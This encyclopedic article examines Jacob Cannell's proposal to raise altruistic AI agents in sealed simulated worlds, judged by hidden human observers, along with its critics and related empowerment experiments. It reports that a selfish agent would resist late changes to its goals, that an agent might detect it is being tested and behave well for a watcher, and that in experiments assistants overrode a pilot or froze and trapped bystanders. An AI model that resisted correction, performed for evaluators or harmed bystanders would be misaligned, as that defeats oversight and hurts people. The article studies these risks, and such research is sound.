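# "LOVE in a simbox": Jacob Cannell's proposal to raise aligned AI in simulated worlds

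## The proposal and the view of the brain behind it

"LOVE in a simbox" is a proposal for building AI that acts for the good of others and can learn and do most of what a capable human can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Jacob Cannell, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, published it on 28 September 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. Developers would test many designs for a learning agent by letting small societies of agents grow up in simboxes (simulation sandboxes), which are sealed simulated worlds whose inhabitants do not know they are in a simulation. Human judges would score how each agent treats the others. The developers would keep the designs that produce capable and altruistic agents, improve them, and test them again in richer worlds. Once a design had passed at about human level, they would train a new agent of that design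 in the real world, where it would learn about real people and come to act on their behalf.

LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", meaning that the agent should promote either what others want or their power over their own future. Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world where other agents would steer it if they could. Because this definition doesn't mention humans, a simulated villager can be more or less aligned with its neighbours, and developers can measure alignment in a world with no humans in it. Cannell models this approach on ordinary engineering. Carmakers test their cars in simulation, and researchers in deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks on data) have made progress by competing on shared benchmarks. He calls it a "reasonable (if optimistic) hypothesis"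 that the same method could lead all the way to aligned AGI.

Cannell names two forerunners of the proposal, a comment he wrote in 2016 and a post from 2010. The post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010), proposed raising a community of AIs that would believe they were human and would not try to escape, because they would not believe there was anywhere to escape to. He guessed that the technology would exist by about 2020 to 2030. That version relied largely on the AIs' ignorance for safety. When a commenter objected that many humans are unfriendly, Cannell answered that the sandbox was an additional safeguard, compatible with any other. By 2022, he also intended the simulated world to let developers test whether a design works.

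### A learning machine and its surroundings

Raising an AI makes sense only if AGI will develop through experience, as a child does. Cannell expects it to because he thinks it will resemble the brain. In his view, the brain has one powerful general learning algorithm, with which it learns language, physical intuition, how to deal with other people and so on. He named this picture the "universal learning machine" in 2015. Some psychologists hold nearly the opposite view, that natural selection built separate mental machinery for each of these abilities. Cannell also thinks that the human brain is a primate brain made larger, and that its new abilities came with the increase in size.

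Cannell also argues that brains already compute about as efficiently as physics permits, so engineers who keep improving their chips and algorithms must converge on something brain-like. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AGI, does not see how this conclusion follows. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he leaves open whether brains are near the limits and asks why a wildly different algorithm could not approach the same limits. His objection seems logically right, because an efficiency limit constrains how much computation a joule can power, and many different programs might use that computation well.

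Cannell's evidence from deep learning is more concrete. He lists parts of modern networks that match known features of the brain, including the attention mechanism of transformers (the network design behind today's language models), which he regards as equivalent to fast-changing synapses. He also cites studies in which the internal activity of large vision networks predicts activity in the visual cortex almost as well as measurement noise allows. The matching parts are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Byrnes notes, AI researchers took several of these ideas from neuroscience. Byrnes gives more weight to methods that researchers invented first and only later found in the brain. Temporal difference learning, in which a learner uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, is arguably an example. Cannell himself attributes the match with the visual cortex to a shared task, since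 both systems learn to predict their sensory input. Two quite different learning algorithms might learn similar things just because they share that task.

This leads Cannell to the premise on which the simbox depends most, that designers shape an AGI mainly through its training environment. A learning system's objective, starting architecture and training data determine what it becomes. He argues that intelligent systems end up with much the same main objective, and that architecture constrains little because learning reshapes it. On this view, an AGI that grows up among human language and culture will have a recognisably human sort of mind.

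Byrnes agrees with Cannell about the learning algorithm but not about the desires it would produce. He expects that a thousand brain-like learners with different reward functions could each end up with wildly different desires, even if they all behaved alike for a while. Cannell's own plan gives this objection some support, because developers would have little reason to search through many agent designs for an altruistic one if the environment almost entirely determined an agent's values. The premise about environment explains why an AGI might think in familiar concepts, but whether it will care about anyone depends on the value its reward system attaches to those concepts.

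### Empowerment

The objective on which Cannell thinks intelligent systems converge is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's possible actions can influence its future. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, took the definition from the mathematics of communication. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver. The mutual information between the two signals is the number of bits that the received signal carries, on average, about the sent one, and the capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing signals can achieve. Now let the agent's next few actions be the sent signal, and let the state of the world afterwards be the received one. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

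E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, p(a) the probabilities with which the agent chooses among the possible sequences, S the later state, and I the mutual information. The mutual information I(A; S) equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state in bits and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world, the actions determine the later state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when the agent chooses its actions so that every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of reachable states.

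A person in a locked room who can bring about 4 different states has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If someone opens the door and the number of reachable states rises to 16, the person's empowerment rises to 4 bits. This is true even if the person doesn't move, because empowerment measures what an agent could do. An agent with a hundred available actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero.

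Klyubin and colleagues computed the quantity in small grid worlds. An agent that can step to any neighbouring cell or stand still can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives about 5.93 bits. The figure falls as low as 5.86 near an immovable box, which blocks some paths. It rises as high as 7.79 near a box that the agent can see and push, because the agent can then also choose where the box ends up. The formula has no term for boxes, so these differences come entirely from how the box changes what the agent can bring about.

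Their version differs from Cannell's only in that the channel ends at the agent's own later sensor reading instead of the state of the world. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) gives Cannell's reason for preferring world states: an agent that wants to control its sensors can score highly by moving in front of a mirror, without any power over anything else. Using world states largely removes this problem, but another remains. Some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to you right now, and a naive calculation counts that money as within your reach, even though you could never work out which keys to press. A usable measure has to count only the actions that an agent could feasibly find. Cannell expects any powerful AI, whether selfish or kind, to need a good approximation that does this.

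Cannell puts empowerment at the centre of human psychology because reproduction is too far off for a brain to plan for explicitly. He estimates that a person reproduces some 32 years after birth, which is about 10¹¹ neural cycles at a hundred cycles a second. Power, health, knowledge and allies are useful on almost any route to reproduction, so natural selection would favour brains that pursue those. Cannell derives curiosity, the wish for status and even fun from this drive for empowerment, but he makes an exception for sex and for attachment to family and allies. His alignment proposal is largely to direct the same drive at someone else's empowerment.

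### Neighbouring views of human motivation

Byrnes shares more of this picture than almost any other critic of the proposal. He too expects brain-like research to reach AGI first, and would like to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into an AI. But he distinguishes the cortex and several connected regions, which learn, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many small innate circuits. Each circuit does a particular job, and together they calculate the reward that the rest of the brain learns from. He expects these innate drives to be more numerous and intricate than Cannell does. His rough guess is that Cannell has about 5 separable social reactions in mind, while he himself would expect 30.

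The two men debated this using the example of landscape painting. Surveys find that people in many countries like pictures with water and trees. Byrnes suspects this comes from a crude innate response to certain visual patterns, which would once have kept our ancestors in good habitats. Cannell thinks it comes from curiosity, because people expect to learn something from such scenes. Byrnes asked about a river view that someone has had from the same window for three years, without ever seeing a boat or an animal on the river. He put the view's information value at roughly zero. Cannell put it well above that because the light and weather change. Neither theory predicts precisely which pictures people will hang on their walls, and the two men did not settle the question.

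Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than their exchange suggests. When Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said that sounded reasonable. They now differ mostly on how much work lies ahead. A handful of social instincts might be worked out with some careful thought and the existing literature, but thirty would take a long research programme, and Byrnes finds that the literature mostly doesn't answer his questions. Cannell replied that reverse engineering these instincts, then testing and improving them in simulation, is much of the research project he is proposing.

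Shard theory, which appeared a few months before Cannell's post, also starts from learning within a lifetime. Pope, Turner and colleagues set it out in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts that began in July of that year. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), introduced it as a perspective that looks for what AI training and human learning have in common. The theory describes values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each formed by past reward and active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley institute where Alex Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough such moments, the person has a standing inclination towards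 friendship. David Udell's overview, also called *Shard Theory* (2022), describes the aim as explaining how a learner's values depend on its schedule of reinforcement.

One post in the original series argues that the genome has no access to learned values, because where a concept will form in the brain cannot be predicted. Cannell considers this difficulty fundamental. His account of altruism relies heavily on his proposed solution, in which a crude innate detector locates its learned counterpart.

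Cannell disagrees with shard theory about how values are organised. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* he writes that "all of those 'shards'" form a tree, with reproductive fitness at the root and empowerment as the main branch. If so, an AI that protects people's empowerment will protect most of what they value without having to learn each value separately. Shard theory offers no such shortcut, since it treats a shard as simply the product of a history of reward. In the comments on that post, Byrnes argued that status and fun may exist because they once served empowerment, but that people want them for their own sake. Cannell granted that evolution had given us approximations of empowerment, including curiosity and fun. This concession matters because an approximation can diverge from empowerment, and a person may then prefer the approximation.

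### The forecasts of 2022 in late 2026

Gunnar Zarncke, commenting on the proposal, charged Cannell with overconfidence. Some of the claims are now old enough to check.

Cannell expected AGI most likely in the 2020s, and Byrnes reports that Cannell put the probability at 75 percent by 2032. He thought hardware limited progress more than ideas did, so once many groups could afford as much computing as a brain uses in growing up, one of them would find the algorithm. Byrnes expected it to take longer, allowing 5 to 30 years to find the missing ideas and another 5 to 10 to make them work. He observed that useful algorithms sometimes turn up decades after they could have. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. People still dispute whether that amounts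 to AGI, but Cannell's forecast of the timing looks better than Byrnes's.

Cannell was less accurate about the route to AGI. He thought transformers "in current form" were unlikely to reach it, because memory is slow relative to computation. A high-end graphics chip of 2022 could perform roughly a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, so a network runs efficiently on such a chip only if it uses each number it fetches many times. Transformers manage this by processing about a thousand successive steps of a text at once, but they give up recurrence, the feeding of a network's results back into itself, which Cannell considered necessary for long trains of thought. He expected that giving the model a scratchpad to write on and then read from would help somewhat, but that delay would still badly constrain it.

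The scratchpad turned out to be far more useful than that. Today's leading models still descend from the transformer, and they work through hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning that they read back as they go. Cannell's sentence isn't plainly false, because he qualified it with "in current form" and the transformers of 2022 did not do this well. His expectation that AGI would probably need new ways of running large networks, or else more brain-like chips, has held up less well.

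The way models are trained is even further from what Cannell had in mind. Leading developers train their models on vast amounts of human text and then refine them with practice tasks and feedback. None of them raises agents from infancy in a simulated society. Cannell was right that advanced AI would absorb human language and knowledge, and in that sense the training environment did turn out to be a powerful way to shape AI. But his plan calls for agents that know only what their own world has taught them, and a model trained on much of the internet has learned about computers, simulations and AI testing before anyone puts it in a sandbox.

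## How a self-interested learner is meant to come to care about others

An agent in Cannell's plan starts out selfish. At first it knows nothing about anyone else, so it can't want anything on their behalf, and rewards are too rare for it to learn from them alone. Cannell therefore has it seek its own empowerment, helped by curiosity, so that it explores and learns what its actions do. As it grows up among others, it develops a world model, which predicts what will happen. Because much of that depends on the others, the model comes to include what they want and are likely to do. A further mechanism connects this knowledge to the agent's own goals, and the agent should be altruistic by the end of its development.

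Making a selfish planner altruistic may take less change than it seems. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that the two kinds of planner share almost all their machinery. Both predict possible futures, find particular agents in them and estimate how much power those agents would have. The altruistic planner differs in scoring each future by the power of others instead of its own. Cannell also describes a variant based on values, in which the agent's new goal is a weighted average of what it thinks others want, with more weight for those who are altruistic.

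If so little separates an altruistic agent from a selfish one, a small fault in the connection could produce a capable but selfish agent. Developers might not notice, because Cannell expects both kinds to act alike for some time. An altruist, like a selfish agent, needs knowledge and resources before it can do much for anyone.

The shift to altruism must also be timed carefully. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell warns that an agent that turns altruistic too soon may stop learning well, or may serve others whom it barely understands. If the shift comes too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Peter McCluskey, in *Blog post review* (2022), expects such an agent to resist if developers wait too long to change its goals. Resisting would serve its original goal, since an agent that wants power for itself loses by becoming someone else's servant. He also doubts that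 an agent's goals will take a form that developers can easily edit. Cannell's preferred mechanism would work from inside as the agent grows, without developers stepping in, but it would still have to finish before the agent could recognise and obstruct it. Cannell calls the balance tricky and leaves it to testing.

### Finding one circuit among billions

Cannell thinks learning what others want is the easy part, because an agent that lives among others has to work out their goals to predict what they will do. In the comments on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Charlie Steiner objected that there are many accurate ways to model people, and that most are unsuitable as a guide to what is good for them. For example, a smoker who hopes to quit will probably light another cigarette tonight. One model may predict this from a desire to smoke and another from an unwanted addiction, and both may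 be equally accurate. An AI that acted on the first model would buy the smoker cigarettes. Steiner partly changed his mind after discussing this with Cannell. The objection still applies to some extent to the variant based on values, but less to empowerment, which Cannell recommends partly because the agent then doesn't need a detailed account of anyone's values.

Cannell sees the grounding problem as the harder task. An agent's goal system is fixed from the start, but the concept it should act on forms later, at an unknown time and somewhere among billions of connections. The problem is how the goal system can locate that concept.

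Cannell proposes correlation-guided proxy matching, or proxy matching for short. Newborn babies provide the clearest example. Humans seem to be born with a crude face detector in the brainstem. According to Byrnes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, it detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to produce. The cortex starts out more or less random and gradually learns to recognise things, including faces. Once it has a circuit for faces, that circuit tends to be active at the same time as the innate detector. The brain can use this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect it to the innate systems that make a baby care about faces. Those systems then benefit from everything the cortex learns about faces.

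The innate detector can be quite inaccurate and still distinguish a face circuit from an unrelated one. Suppose a face is in view a tenth of the time, and the detector fires at 60 percent of faces and 5 percent of everything else. Its correlation with a perfect face circuit is then about 0.54, compared with roughly zero for a circuit that responds to something unrelated.

But the procedure picks whichever learned circuit matches the detector best, and a circuit for three dark blobs would match it better than one for faces. This probably doesn't happen in babies because they see many faces and few bare triangles of blobs, so the cortex is unlikely to learn the blobs separately. Matching also depends on a fairly normal early life. Cannell cites imprinting as a case where it can fail, as when a newly hatched gosling attaches to a person. An engineer who wanted an agent to care about other people's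 interests would need a detector that nothing else in the world where the agent grows up matches as well.

### Where the detector could come from

One option is to copy human empathy. People show their feelings through signs such as facial expression, voice and pupil size, and Cannell thinks innate circuits detect these signs in others. The signs would help the brain find its learned representation of what someone else is feeling. When a person imagines doing something, the same representation predicts how others would feel about it, and the prediction affects the person's choice.

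Cannell thinks duplicating all these cues would be rather complex. McCluskey is more worried that nobody knows how much depends on the genetic nudges that make people learn altruism. He accepts that people mostly learn it, but thinks those nudges may have taken half a billion years to evolve.

Cannell prefers a shortcut that evolution never had. Developers would raise some early agents in a simulated world, then examine their neural networks with interpretability tools to find the circuit that represents what other agents want. They would cut this circuit out, simplify it and build it into the next agent as its innate detector. Byrnes considers this a perfectly good idea that might not work, and he would like a strong positive reason to believe that it will.

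In the comments on Cannell's proposal, he also asked which proxy an agent could compute in the real world. The developers of a simulation can read the state of every inhabitant from the program, but no such record exists for real people. An extracted circuit partly answers this objection because it works from what an agent perceives or infers. It would still have to recognise what real people want after learning about simulated ones.

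A detector can correctly recognise someone's situation and still produce the wrong motive. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels bad on learning that another person is helpless. Helping would relieve the feeling, but so would not thinking about them or deciding that they don't count. Byrnes will remain very concerned about this part of the plan until someone names the exact proxy, and he doesn't expect any solution he can think of to produce a pure desire to empower people.

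### Moving a concept into a smarter agent

The commenter TekhneMakre doubted that a concept located in one agent would still guide a smarter one. The debate turned to an agent that makes diamond tools in the video game Minecraft, a helpful example because its goal is much simpler than human welfare.

Suppose developers find the circuit that becomes active when this agent expects to get a diamond pickaxe. They put it into a more capable agent as a proxy, so that the new agent's goal system can find that agent's own concept of a diamond pickaxe. In normal play this would probably work, because any good player needs such a concept and few other things resemble it. But a more capable agent might discover a bug that duplicates items, or a way to alter the game's record of what it is carrying. The first agent never encountered these possibilities, so its circuit does not determine whether the altered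 record counts as having a pickaxe.

Cannell's account deals with part of this difficulty. The old circuit only has to find the right concept early in the new agent's development, and the goal then follows that concept as the agent learns more. This works as long as learning only sharpens the concept. It helps less when the concept splits in two and the agent has to keep caring about the right one. The concept of what other people want can split in more ways than the concept of a pickaxe. It might come to mean what they ask for now, or what they would ask for after a long talk with the AI.

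### External empowerment in small worlds

Suppose the connection works, and the agent wants to raise other people's empowerment instead of its own. Cannell calls this goal external empowerment, and researchers had tried a simple form of it a year before his proposal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) first trained a "leader" agent to collect an apple. They then stopped the leader's learning and trained an assistant, which never learned that the leader wanted the apple. The assistant's only reward was the leader's "choice", measured for instance as the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of moves.

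In one grid world the apple lay behind a door, which stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. In another the door was always open, but the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, and the assistant only had to keep out of the way. The researchers varied how far ahead the assistant looked (1, 3 or 12 moves) and how much it valued the leader's later choices. When it looked far enough ahead and valued those choices enough, it held the door open in the first world and stood aside in the second.

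When the assistant looked only a short way ahead but still gave later choices a high weight, it stood at the entrance to the passage and blocked the leader from the only thing the leader wanted. The passage was a dead end with few possible moves, so by the assistant's measure the leader was better off outside.

Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method by Yuqing Du and colleagues, was even more sensitive to the horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it at every horizon from 1 to 12 moves, and only a horizon of 2 produced an assistant that both opened the door in one world and left the passage clear in the other.

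The more complex tests went better. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the assistant became about as useful to the leader as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants protected the leader better than assistants trained on its reward did. The researchers suggest this was because the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward changes mainly when somebody catches the leader. In another test, an assistant distributed resources to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34 percent of the time when distribution was random, and about 8 percent of the time when the assistant was trained on either their preferences or their choice.

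These results make external empowerment look like a reasonable default when an assistant doesn't know what someone wants. It also has some theoretical support. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that if one action leads to everything another offers and more, most possible goals favour the first action. The exceptions include the goal of the leader whose apple lay in the dead end.

The measure used for foraging and tag is also a little odd. To save computation, the researchers measured choice by how evenly the leader's probabilities were spread over its next moves, so a leader with one obviously best move scores low, though it may be doing very well. They calculated the score themselves and gave it to the assistant, so the experiments avoid the grounding problem, as Cannell acknowledges.

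### Influence without control

Byrnes raised a stranger problem in the comments on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Suppose an AI prepares 10,000 different futures and lets the pattern of your blinks select one, without telling you. It would only need to record whether you blink at each of fourteen moments, since that allows 16,384 patterns. Your blinks determine which future comes about, so your empowerment is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. That is more than three times the 4 bits of the person in the unlocked room, even though you have no real control over anything.

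Another commenter proposed a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person might even know this, but couldn't aim for any particular outcome.

These cases resemble the cryptocurrency keystrokes, which Cannell addressed by counting only actions an agent could feasibly find. He expects any powerful AI to have a measure that does this, since even a selfish AI needs one.

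This seems only partly right. An AI that overestimates its own power can learn from its mistake when its plans fail, but if it overestimates yours, its plans may still succeed and it may not notice the error. It also needs to know what you understand about your situation, which is harder than knowing what it understands itself. Cannell's suggested fix would rule out the blinking case, but someone still has to define it for other people's power and check that the AI has learned it.

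### Power that nobody may spend

Steiner and Byrnes have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect measure of empowerment. People want power largely so that they can use it, and using it often leaves them with less, as when they spend money. An AI that wants people to have as much power as possible in the future will want them to save and never spend. Worse, it will want them to *want* to save. Byrnes notes that if the AI always cares about people's later power, the time to use that power never comes, even at the end of the universe.

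Cannell replies that, in the long run, seeking power and seeking what you value lead to the same plans. He expresses the idea roughly like this:

lim β→1 of plan(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ lim β→1 of plan(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ))

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much a person values that state, and P is how much power the person has in it. The discount factor β sets how much the future counts. With β at 0.9, something 50 steps away has about 0.5 percent of its full weight, and with β at 0.99 it has about 61 percent. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, a planner that maximises power chooses nearly the same course as one that maximises value.

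This is plausible for the early part of a long plan, because health, knowledge and resources are useful for nearly any purpose. But Byrnes's objection is about the end of the plan, when people would use their power to get the things they care about. A planner that cares only about P has no reason ever to reach that point.

The first of Cannell's two answers to Byrnes's objection is a deadline. If an AI's goal is to make people as powerful as possible in 2048, it won't care how they use that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would remove the specific problem he raised, but the AI could still change people before the deadline. He asks how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday from one that spends Monday brainwashing the recipient to be more power-hungry. Cannell thinks a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively by itself,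 and that it would have to keep the recipient recognisably the same person. Steiner objects that an AI that treats identity only as a limit on its plans will still make every change the limit allows.

The other solution is to have the AI learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. Cannell thinks short-term wants are much easier to model. Commenters had pointed to people who give up options on purpose, such as tourists on a deep submarine trip, and he agreed that pure empowerment would handle such cases badly. This is why the title of his post on empowerment includes "almost".

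The combination is better than empowerment alone, but people also value some long-term things for their own sake. Byrnes imagines an AI that removes people's feelings of trust and friendship and instead coordinates them more efficiently through a system of automatic contracts. He wants those feelings to survive into the distant future, and a model of people's short-term desires wouldn't guarantee that. He suspects that once an AI has learned enough about human values to prevent such outcomes, the empowerment part will be unnecessary or even harmful.

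### Assistants trained to empower people

Some of these difficulties already appear in small experiments. One commenter cited a test in which Du and colleagues had an AI copilot help people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell attributed this to the settings and to how short the game was. He argued that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and years of life followed touchdown.

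Recent work has moved from simple games to software that people might use. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest code. They chose a point in each of a set of human-written programs and used another language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. It therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the real decisions to the programmer.

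Eighteen programmers compared the new assistant with a strong baseline and preferred it 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was nearly three times as high with the new assistant as with a conventionally fine-tuned one.

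The result is encouraging because this assistant leaves people to use their power. But it learned from the predictability of text, which is a rough proxy for empowerment. It also made 38 percent fewer suggestions, so some of its appeal may come from interrupting less. And it doesn't act over a long enough period to hoard anything on the programmer's behalf.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects others. They put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grid worlds with movable boxes, and counted how often a trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, and others tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each figure below comes from 100 randomly generated layouts.

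| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the spot the bystander was trying to reach, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on that spot itself. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because clearing a way out never helped the user.

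For the less capable assistants, the choice of goal made no significant difference. Among the more capable ones, those that used empowerment did much less damage than those that inferred goals, which gives Cannell's approach some support. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing the bystander gained little. Even so, the best figure in the table is 27 percent, and it comes from worlds of 25 squares in which the assistants measured empowerment only three moves ahead.

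The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the goal with equal weight. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Cannell plans for AI to empower humanity broadly, so an AI of his design would also have to choose how to weight billions of people, and he leaves open how it should add their power together.

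## The simulated worlds and whether agents could stay unaware of them

Cannell leaves much of this design to trial and error, including the timing of the shift to altruism. The trials would take place in simboxes, and the simplest one in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* is a text role-playing game. Agents type commands, including anything they want to say to each other, and a language model describes what each agent then sees and hears. A later simbox might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced ones would look completely real to their agents. The physics doesn't have to match ours, since Cannell thinks an intelligent agent can learn the rules of whatever world it grows up in.

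Most of the advanced simboxes would be fantasy worlds, with magic in place of technology. Developers want to know whether a design could produce inventors as well as altruists, and a system of magic with hidden rules gives agents a hard puzzle they have practical reasons to solve. Magic also lets a short simulation cover the equivalent of a long history of technical progress. One spell might be able to destroy the world, as nuclear weapons could, and another might raise the dead, which Cannell treats as the counterpart of copying a mind into a computer. He expects a good world to produce a familiar story, in which somebody grows up on an adventure, gains great powers, defeats their rivals and either saves or destroys the world.

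Human writers would design these worlds with help from language models, and people might enter them as avatars to guide the first agents. McCluskey wonders how much new fiction would be needed from writers who think like security experts, because developers might have to keep nearly all existing literature out. A language model that narrates a world poses a similar difficulty, because it was trained on text about computers and the agents would directly see any slip it made.

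### Judges the agents never meet

Developers would steer agents into situations where one agent's choice matters a great deal to others. Randomly chosen panels of human observers would score the choice, and developers could later train narrow AI systems to predict those scores, so that judging keeps pace with the number of agents. The judges could also inspect an agent's thoughts. Cannell expects brain-like agents to have an inner monologue that people can read and a searchable record of past thoughts. In *Blog post review*, McCluskey is unsure what would make the monologue readable and expects translating it into English to take significant effort. Cannell wants each agent scored many times over its life, because even a very altruistic adult may have been a selfish child.

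A model trained on human ratings can learn to impress the people who rate it. A simbox agent never receives its judges' scores and doesn't know that judges exist, so it can't learn to perform for them.

But developers still select designs by their scores. Suppose they test 1,000 designs, of which 10 produce real altruists. The judges pass 9 of those 10 and mistakenly pass 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. About two-thirds of the designs that pass are then failures, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone. More rounds in different worlds would help if the judges' mistakes were independent, but not if they made the same mistake every time.

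For the most promising designs, Cannell proposes a final test in which one agent has already taken over its world. Through some last, powerful magic, this agent can either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule permanently and leave them dead. The choice stands in for the real question of whether an AGI would empower people even if it had to sacrifice a great deal.

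McCluskey hoped that a simbox would show clearly whether an AGI helps others or conquers the world. Cannell replied that an aligned agent might do both, by taking over to stop a selfish one from doing so. Its behavior afterwards is what counts. The winner's final choice is still hard to interpret without reading its thoughts, since a kind agent might refuse to die because it doesn't trust the magic or thinks it could do more good alive.

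In another version, the losers do the judging. Developers run several worlds side by side and, at the end, copy out every agent except the winners, including the dead. These agents examine how each world turned out and choose the one they want to live in. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism in economics, which charges each participant for the net effect of its presence on everyone else. He gives no formula, but in the same spirit a winner's altruism would be

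A = Σⱼ [vⱼ(world with the winner's choices) − vⱼ(world without them)]

The sum covers every agent except the winner, and vⱼ is how much agent j values a world. If three losers value the winner's world at 8, 6 and 5, and would have valued the alternative at 4 each, the winner scores 19 − 12 = 7. In practice, the losers' choices would only show which worlds they prefer, not by how much. With this version, human judges don't have to guess what a simulated villager wants. However, developers would have to tell the losers about the other worlds, and could never again use those agents as unaware test subjects.

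### The case for unawareness

The scores mean much less if agents have sim-awareness, meaning they know or suspect that their world is simulated or that someone is testing them. Cannell thinks developers can prevent this fairly easily. His agents would live in low-tech worlds and have no words for computation or simulation. Their senses would develop to fit those worlds. An agent that grew up in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four dimensions of space.

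Cannell also doubts that intelligence alone would let an agent discover that its world is simulated. He imagines a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. Such a person would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer, because what a mind can do depends on the knowledge available to it. Cannell accepts that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short lifetime of observations. But he thinks this would take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation has, and that developers would notice.

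Little information would pass between worlds. Agents would generally be born and die in the same simulation, and for most of them developers would extract only a score. Because computer memory is scarce, many agents would share most of their minds, and Cannell would spread these near-copies across parallel worlds so that they don't meet. But he also suggests that an agent might experience its copies' memories as dreams, which seems to let information pass between worlds after all. An agent that woke up with a skill it had never practised would have some reason to wonder about its world.

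Unawareness would also make it easier to change an agent's goals. McCluskey had expected an agent to resist if developers tried this too late. Cannell replied that an agent in a simbox wouldn't know it had developers, and McCluskey agreed, saying he saw no likely way for it to resist. This wouldn't apply to the final agent, which would grow up in the real world and could learn how people made it.

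### Why Cannell worries more about religion

Long before computers, people suspected that the world might not be real. Cannell says that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world and that some Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements, held an early version of it. He isn't concerned about escape, because suspecting that the world is simulated falls far short of knowing how to leave it. But an agent can spoil the test without escaping if it believes that someone is watching and will reward good behaviour.

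If a villager who expects a god to judge it after death shares its food during a famine, the judges can't tell whether it cares about its neighbours or about reaching paradise. Inspecting its thoughts for every important decision might take too many resources. Cannell would prefer worlds whose religions have no divine judgement, or whose gods reward something unrelated to altruism. His example of an arbitrary afterlife is the Aztec one, in which warriors who died in battle accompanied the sun, and people who drowned or were killed by lightning went to a separate paradise.

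Judging by history, this would be difficult. Cannell observes that people keep coming to believe in an afterlife with some form of judgement, and that if our own world is a simbox, it seems poorly designed. He finds some hope in Greek philosophy and Confucianism. McCluskey takes the concern as a sign that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble humans. He also thinks that religions such as Christianity and Islam need larger populations than a simbox could support. That seems only partly reassuring, since by Cannell's account even the earliest religions typically included some judgement after death.

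### Glitches, giant computers and convincing company

The commenter lukehmiles objected that curious agents would find glitches in the simulation and exploit them. Agents built to explore do seem likely to do this. But a glitch needn't make them suspect a simulation. In a world with magic, a sword that duplicates itself would look like another instance of magic. The greater danger may be that an agent compromises the test by gaining powers the developers never planned for.

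McCluskey was more concerned about ambition. A small village might expose many kinds of psychopath, but it wouldn't show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources might also never become as ambitious as it would in ours. So he wanted most simboxes to look as though they could support computing on an astronomical scale. An agent might then try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation couldn't run, and the failure might reveal that its world was simulated. McCluskey guessed that developers would shut the world down at that point.

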